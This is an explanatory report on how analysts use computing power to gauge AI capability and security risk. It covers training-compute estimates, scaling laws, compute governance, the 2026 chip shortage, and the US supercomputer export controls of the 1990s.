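# Computing Power as a Measure of AI's Military, Intelligence and Biotechnology Applications

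## What do analysts count when they count computing power?

Computing power, or "compute", can mean either the arithmetic used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) or the hardware that performs it. Governments and analysts use it to judge how capable a country's or company's AI could be, and what that AI could mean for war, espionage and biology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. European law places extra duties on models whose training exceeds a fixed number of operations. In the 1990s, the US government was already rating computers by speed to decide which ones foreign militaries should not have.

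Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, and add the skilled people who combine them. They argue for watching compute in particular because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to track. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can count, in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. But analysts use "compute" for the speed of a chip, the size of a cluster, the operations in one training run and a country's total stock, and a figure for one of these can be a poor guide to the others.

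### Speeds, clusters and stocks

An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations that AI models need, mostly vast numbers of multiplications and additions done at the same time. Analysts count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip to which analysts usually compare others, reaches at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second.

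A chip's peak speed depends on the kind of number it processes. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, it gave a preliminary peak of 30 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers on the chip's ordinary circuits. On the circuits meant for AI, the peak was 1,000 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion for 8-bit ones, which are less exact but quicker to multiply. Both AI figures double with "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero in networks that have zeros in the right places. The 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's current specification sheet, 1,979 trillion, includes this doubling, as an asterisk indicates. An analyst who misses the asterisk and multiplies that speed by a number of chips will overstate the owner's computing power by a factor of two.

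Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" to mean any amount of compute that works as a single system, usually inside one data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, puts the cluster there at about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The site probably runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and the H100-equivalent expresses the computing power of other chips as a number of H100s. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) compares chips by their top speed on 8-bit numbers, so about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100. This measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both affect what a cluster can do.

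A stock is the sum of all such chips in a country or in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative world sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five best-equipped developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) together probably had less than half of the working stock. Much of the rest may serve smaller developers, cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts.

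Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are by location, but a chip in one country can belong to a company from another and be used by a customer in a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

### The operations in one training run

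A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged to predict what comes next in a text. Parameters are commonly called "weights", so a model that anyone can download and run is called "open-weight". Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models average 3.94 characters of English. During training, the model predicts a token, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

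Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as the distance a car covers is measured in miles and its speed in miles per hour. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an A100, the predecessor of the H100, with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

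Nobody needs a meter on the chips to estimate the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives a short formula from the way a neural network does its sums. To make a prediction (the "forward pass"), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. To learn from the error (the "backward pass"), the computer works out how the error depends on each parameter, and also how it depends on the inputs to each layer of the network. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP. Hence the approximation:

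training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. The formula can also estimate training tokens from a compute budget. Meta's budget for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's. That implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

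The usual mistake is to count too many parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, count toward the computation. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The correct calculation uses the 13 billion and gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also the figure in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data. Using 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times too high and more than was used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

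Analysts agree less on where training ends. After the main run ("pre-training"), developers refine a model with further rounds of training on smaller, more targeted datasets. Heim and Koessler would exclude these rounds from the count because refinement usually added around 1% to the operations. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. They also acknowledge that refinement can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their percentages date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into teaching models to reason by trial and error, and the case for excluding the later rounds has weakened since.

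Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 350 billion FLOP for each token GPT-3 processes. A model's total inference compute therefore overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. A single answer takes very little compute, but a service with millions of users can need more than training did.

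FLOP/s is also a weaker guide to inference, because memory and the links between chips can limit speed as much as arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold.

### From operations to chips and days

Analysts who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. The same guide uses OpenAI's ImageGPT as an example. Training it took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500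 days. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute based on either model size and training data or hardware time. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports examples of both from the Commission's guidelines. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, is estimated at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another, trained for 370,000 H100-hours, is estimated at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed.

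The same calculation can also convert a number of operations into a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first notable model to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that about 30 will have done so by the start of 2027 if current trends continue. A chip running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or about 97 days on 30,000 chips.

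The 40% utilisation figure is uncertain. At 50% the same run takes 77 days, and at 30% it takes 129. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average utilisation of 35.7% for models without separate experts and 22.0% for models with 32 of them. At 22% the run would last almost six months. Those were small experimental models, and a company with a billion-dollar cluster has a strong incentive to tune its software better. Still, an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates could easily misjudge the total computation by a factor of two.

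The same arithmetic puts clusters and stocks in proportion. The Horinger site could, on paper, finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. The 16 million H100-equivalents at work in the world at the end of 2025 could have done it in little more than four hours, had anyone been able to wire them together. So a country's total stock hardly limits whether it can carry out one run of this size. The harder condition is that a single developer gets tens of thousands of chips, in one cluster, for months. (The total matters more for running models at scale and for the many experiments that come before a big run.)

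Chip speed alone is a poor guide to the growth of training compute, because most of that growth came from using more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI has split the growth, about 4.2-fold a year, into three parts: each year chips became 1.4 times as fast, developers used 1.7 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.5 times as long.

Epoch AI's guide grades its estimates of computing power by their 90% ranges. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, so a speculative range covers a nearly thousandfold spread. The estimate for GPT-4, for which the group had only second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, is classed as speculative. Security analysts mostly care about developers who publish little, so they will often be working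 with speculative estimates.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its scores on standard tests, and it warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute relates to scores. The same warning applies to threat assessment, because an analyst who has inferred a model's compute from its performance can't then use that compute as independent evidence of how well the model performs.

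### From chips to a threat

Compute-based threat assessment means judging how dangerous an actor or a model is by the computing power behind it. Sastry and colleagues propose a version in which governments use public information about compute to estimate an actor's current or future AI capabilities. The reasoning is that an actor with enough chips can carry out a large training run, which tends to produce a capable model, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Engineers can then turn the model into an application that a soldier, a spy or a biologist can use, and the application makes the actor more dangerous.

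Each link can fail, and the following sections examine them in turn. The chips may be used to select adverts. The training run may waste computation on poor data or outdated methods. A capable model may never reach the people who could use it to fight, and even if an application does, it may make little difference if the force lacks ammunition or the government does not want to attack. These doubts compound, so an analyst who is 80% sure of each of the four links, given the one before, should be only about 41% sure of the whole chain.

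People also infer that an actor with few chips poses little danger, and much of the case for export controls rests on that inference. But it can fail, because someone who downloads or steals a finished model doesn't need to train one. Some capable models also never needed a large training run. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outperformed humans at predicting how proteins fold after fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about a month.

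## Why is computing power treated as the key input to advanced AI?

Analysts who treat computing power as the key input to advanced AI usually give two reasons. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and governments can observe and withhold it more easily than AI's other inputs. Either claim could be true without the other. Talented researchers, for instance, might matter more than chips and still be much harder to count. An analyst who confuses the two claims may treat computing power as the most important input because it is the easiest to measure.

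The usual framework for comparing AI's inputs comes from Buchanan (2020), *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, a report for national security officials. It summarises modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." At the time, policymakers talked constantly about data and algorithms but treated computing power as a boring commodity, according to an extract from a *Foreign Affairs* article on the website of CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the report. People often compared data to oil. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a later essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil instead, because compute is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to armies as well as businesses.

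### What ten times more compute buys

Researchers measure a language model's basic performance by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 13.5%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, provided that the developer chose a sensible model size and had enough data:

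loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The design of the network mattered little. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. An outside analyst may therefore be able to predict a model's performance without knowing its design.

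Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra compute mainly for larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Two developers with the same compute can therefore get quite different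 results, and a scaling law describes the results of a developer who divides compute well between model size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the law a fuller form, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is a floor that even an ideal predictor could not get below, because text is never entirely predictable. The middle term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last is the penalty for limited training data.

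The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found a much better fit. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made matters worse. With the published constants, the equation recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected version recommends about 20:

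loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, which gives a loss of about 1.97. Ten times more compute, split evenly between size and data, reduces the penalties to 0.055 and 0.049 and the loss to 1.92. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. A further tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss to 1.89.

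That return looks poor because most of the remaining loss is a floor that no amount of compute can remove. The first tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts a larger overall reduction because it has no floor, though they expected the curve to flatten eventually.

Researchers fitted all of these equations to past training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, calls a scaling law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests how well Hoffmann and colleagues' equation predicts the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, and finds that the equation's errors grow as the gap in compute widens. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident in predictions about a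 rival's next model, but much less confident about a model trained with a thousand times the compute.

### From lower loss to useful skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a lower figure does not show that a model has learned any particular skill. Small improvements can also produce sudden jumps in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers disagree about such jumps. Some attribute them partly to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Others reply that success in the real world is often all-or-nothing too. The reply is persuasive in security, where a cyberattack that almost works gives the attacker no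 access.

Some skills may not improve over a given range of compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the scores of ten kinds of small model on eleven tests, as training compute rose from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Scores clearly rose on eight of the tests. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, was only 50.8% at the highest compute, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The remaining test had only 100 questions, too few for a reliable result. Even the largest run used less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the results don't show which skills a frontier model lacks.

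Larger models show a clearer link between compute and test scores. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared released models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP of training compute, most models did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores were about 12 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, but scores varied much more around the trend.

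These slopes probably overstate the effect of compute alone. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and so benefit from better methods. Denain notes that several recent models beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The comparison also leaves out many of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, because outsiders had no estimate of their compute.

Experiments on models trained with the same recipe avoid some of this confusion. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a simple law to predict test accuracy from training compute, without first predicting loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses models trained with less compute to forecast the success rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the smaller training runs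 used at least about a hundredth of the largest run's compute, and became unreliable below that. This result covers one group of models on one benchmark.

The link between compute and capability is looser when comparing models from different developers, as security analysts usually must. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) stresses how much models with similar training compute differ in reasoning and in following instructions, depending on their data and later refinement. It therefore estimates the score attainable with a given amount of compute, which rises with the logarithm of compute along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. Compute is better evidence of how good an actor's model could be than of how good it is, so it is more useful for preparing for the worst case than for describing the present.

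When nobody has tested a model for the skill an analyst is worried about, its general ability is a reasonable substitute. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. But some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Among current models, one that is strong at mathematics may be weaker at hacking than its overall ranking would suggest.

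Scores also depend on how much compute a model gets when it runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that frontier models improved on all seven of the difficult benchmarks it covers when given more inference compute. At the compute budgets developers typically publish, the models still had considerable room to improve in advanced mathematics and cyber tasks, but much less in health and software engineering. An actor with many chips may therefore get better results from a model than its published scores suggest, even if someone else trained it. This makes compute more important overall, but training compute alone becomes a less complete measure.

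Developers' spending is further evidence that compute matters. According to Sastry and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Over the same period, computing performance per dollar doubled every two to two and a half years, a total increase of only about 40- to 90-fold. Companies paid for most of the rest with larger budgets, and they would probably not have kept doing so without results. In October 2026 Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company is well placed to know, but its statement does not separate the effect of compute from that of organisational investment.

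### Why compute is easier to watch and withhold

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a practical target for governments: they can detect it, exclude people from it and quantify it, and only a few companies can supply it. They rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
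| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on deep learning, which needs more compute than some other AI techniques, and that this biases them towards finding compute important. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues also disclose that several of its nineteen co-authors were OpenAI employees, and they say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

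Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a lot of electricity and space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a planned Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a grid connection. A government could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. A visible data centre may also be running ordinary business software rather than AI, since most large data centres contain general-purpose computers.

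Computing power is excludable because a chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can cut off other users. Most developers rent their chips, so the owner can refuse a customer or expel an intruder. Once someone publishes an algorithm, nobody can control who uses it in this way. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Controlling chips also cannot undo the release or theft of a finished model.

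Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and checking their specifications for arithmetic speed, memory, and how fast data moves within and between them, though they need access to the data centre to count this exactly. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts vary by field and favour older scientists, and they would be a poor measure of the skill of an engineer who keeps a large cluster running.

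Supply is concentrated because a few manufacturing steps are very difficult. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access cannot quickly replace them. Concentration is the most likely of the four properties to change, because a government that faces restrictions has a strong reason to pay for its own suppliers.

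Restrictions on compute may not work for long. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) calls massive amounts of compute "the cost of entry" for training frontier models, but he expects hardware restrictions to slow but not halt the spread of capabilities, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

### The chip shortage of 2026

If compute limits AI, companies with plenty of money should want more chips than they can get. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published by the Center for a New American Security in May 2026, describes such a shortage. Five large technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. In 2024 and 2025 the most common obstacle was electricity for data centres, but by 2026 it was chip production.

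CNAS traces the shortage to caution among manufacturers. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand for AI was rising after the release of ChatGPT. Memory makers were wary because earlier booms had ended in bankruptcies, and TSMC's chief executive worried openly about whether the demand was real. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so later spending could not relieve the shortage in time. TSMC's lines for the newest AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year, and the company delayed maintenance to keep them running.

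Memory was also in short supply. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each additional gigabyte for AI left less for phones and laptops.

Many of the statements that CNAS collects come from executives with a commercial interest, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said that AI companies with twice the compute would earn four times the revenue. Rental prices are stronger evidence. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive, but CNAS found that renting an H100, which went on sale in 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

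The shortage is strong evidence that compute limits the AI business, but weaker evidence that it limits what the best model can do. Much of the demand comes from customers, and CNAS cites examples such as Anthropic's tighter usage limits at busy times of day. But serving customers and building models compete for the same chips, and CNAS says companies may have to make sacrifices such as doing less research and running smaller training runs.

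Some commentators argue that a shortage of computing power can even help developers by forcing them to find efficient methods. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who made this case about China after the release of the DeepSeek R1 model in January 2025. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imported AI chips and companies would sell theirs, but both are buying as many as they can. This reply rebuts the claim that a developer is better off with fewer chips, but it doesn't establish how close an efficient developer can stay to a rival with many more.

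### When another input is the weakest

Shortages of other inputs can also limit an AI project. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that chips can't run without energy, models can't learn without data, and nobody can build or use a model without the right skills. The scarcest input sets the limit, and adding more of the others doesn't raise it.

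Hoffmann and colleagues' equation implies that more compute can't fully make up for a shortage of data. If a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and uses each of them once, the data penalty stays at 0.075 and the loss can't fall below 1.892, however large the model is. A developer with enough data for a balanced run reaches 1.886 with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, and the developer who lacks data can't match that by buying more chips. Talent also matters, but less predictably. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had about as much data and compute as others before them.

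Americans for Responsible Innovation credits China with advantages in energy, data and talent. China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States and has more than a billion internet users, compared with 316 million in the United States. It was forecast to produce 77,000 new doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. But only part of these national totals can go into AI. American data centres used more electricity than Chinese ones in 2024 (184–231 terawatt-hours, compared with 140), and as of 2022 the United States still attracted more of the very best AI researchers.

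If China does have plenty of energy, data and talent, then by the group's own reasoning chips are its limiting input. The group calls chips the most concentrated chokepoint in AI, and repeats a report that DeepSeek lacked the compute to release its R2 model widely. The "weakest input" argument is therefore a good reason to count China's chips. It works better as an objection to judging the United States by its chips, because American companies have more of them and have already run short of power once.

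Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that American debates concentrate on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud computing, where America is strong, and so miss the markets where China could do well, such as AI in everyday devices and its connection to 6G mobile networks. This criticism concerns who will sell and spread AI more than who can build the most capable model. A lead in chips does not settle who will sell and spread AI.

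Buchanan, who later worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, has also come to put more weight on factors other than chips. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, presents a lead in compute as giving the United States time but not safety. The country will lose that lead unless it also builds power capacity, enforces its rules and gets its own government to use AI well.

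## What happened when governments rated military threats by computer speed in the 1990s?

The US government had tried before to use a lead in computing to gain time. In the 1990s it rated each computer by its speed and required a licence to export anything above a set level to countries it distrusted. That level was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1992, and by 2002 it was 190,000 million for exports to Russia and China. For much of that decade, officials, auditors and academics argued about what the number had to do with military danger.

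### The unit and the tiers

Governments rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, cautions that a higher rating meant greater raw speed but not better performance on a given task.

Supercomputers became an export problem in the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began selling them. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) explains that the early controls worked because the machines were large, few and dependent on long support from the maker, so covert buyers had trouble getting and using them. Japan was the only serious rival producer, and the U.S. and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their controls. Manufacturers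 wanted a clear definition of what they could not sell freely, and in 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second. Ordinary engineering workstations had reached a later threshold, 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), by 1993.

That autumn the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS, about ten times the old level. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), Japan objected and would go no higher than 1,500. In 1994 the United States set its general licensing level at 1,500.

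In January 1996 the administration replaced the single level with four tiers of countries. It assigned each country to a tier based on factors such as its weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Latin America, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
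| 3 | Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | For practically any computer, with refusal as the normal answer |

Whether a computer could be exported therefore depended on the buyer as well as the computer's speed. An exporter could send a 5,000-MTOPS computer to Germany or to a civilian Chinese university without a licence, but needed one to send it to a Chinese arms factory, and had almost no chance of sending it to Iran. The exporter had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military. In China, where civilian and military organisations overlapped, this often required information that only the US government had.

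### Three premises and two bounds

The 7,000 and 10,000 levels drew on a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The study rests export controls on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve the problems well, or at all.
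2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue these problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two is false, controls have no purpose. If the third is false, they have no effect.

Goodman and colleagues used these premises to estimate two bounds. The lower bound is the speed below which a determined buyer will get a computer regardless of the rules. They estimated it from the machines already present in countries of concern and from how hard each commercial model was to track, given its size, the number sold, the variety of sellers and the ease of adding processors. They assumed that a new model took at most two years to become uncontrollable. This put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS.

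The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound at which important military applications appear. Setting the control level any higher would leave the computers those applications require uncontrolled. Goodman and colleagues considered nuclear weapons, codebreaking, the design of conventional weapons and military operations. A group of research and design applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, at about 10,000 MTOPS, included battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles and weather forecasts precise enough for military planning.

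Any control threshold from 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS satisfied all three premises, and a cautious government could choose the bottom of that range. A threshold of 3,000 would have covered machines that officials could not track, while one of 8,000 would have left uncontrolled the computers that the first group of applications needed.

The range was narrowing, though. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500, above the first group of applications, by late 1996 or 1997, and to pass 16,000, above both groups, before the end of the decade. They asked for a review at least every twelve months. They also conjectured that most national security applications would run on uncontrollable machines by 2000, if they did not already. They had not had time for a comprehensive review of applications, and they called the hard data on how applications related to computers inadequate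 and often nonexistent.

Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) applied the method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that export controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were many applications of military interest, but few were at once extremely important, likely to be within a hostile country's reach, and dependent on computers that could still be controlled.

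McLoughlin and Fergusson combined figures from both studies in a table, of which this is a part:

| Speed (MTOPS) | Application |
|---|---|
| 4,000–6,000 | Design of a joint-service strike aircraft |
| 8,000–9,000 | Modelling the seabed in shallow water, for submarine design |
| 10,457–21,125 | Nuclear blast simulation |
| 15,500–17,500 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions |
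| 20,000–22,000 | Weather forecasting; effects of blasts on underground structures |
| 21,125 and above | Submarine design; shallow-water acoustics |
| 24,000 and above | Developing templates for automatic target recognition |
| 46,000–76,000 | Three-dimensional shock physics for nuclear weapons |
| 120,000 and above | Processing signals from several lines of towed sonar |

The figure 21,125 appears twice in the table and is so exact that it is probably the rating of one particular computer. If so, the table partly reflects which computers American laboratories happened to own, and another country might have done the same work with less computing power.

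### What the auditors found

By 1997 Congress had learned that seventeen American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Senate subcommittee asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 decision.

GAO objected first to the word "uncontrollable". Goodman and colleagues had defined it as a relation between how hard computers are to track and how willing government and industry are to pay for tracking them, but they had not estimated the cost. Their criteria were also loose. For instance, tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Senator Thad Cochran asked whether unwillingness to pay could by itself make a computer uncontrollable. GAO's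 Harold Johnson agreed that one could read the definition that way.

The auditors also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and the Japanese and German governments had controls similar to the American ones. China's own machines were believed to run at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, while one US official said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. A companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (GAO, 1998), adds that American exporters could not name any sale they had lost to a foreign maker in a Tier 3 country.

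GAO's other, more basic objection was that the Stanford team had described only American military uses of fast computers, when the government had asked how countries of concern could use them. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically. The executive branch did no threat analysis of its own before raising the levels. Officials also could not document why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in Tier 3, when the study they relied on put the limit of control at 4,000–5,000. They told GAO that they had wanted to be conservative and that the meetings had no minutes.

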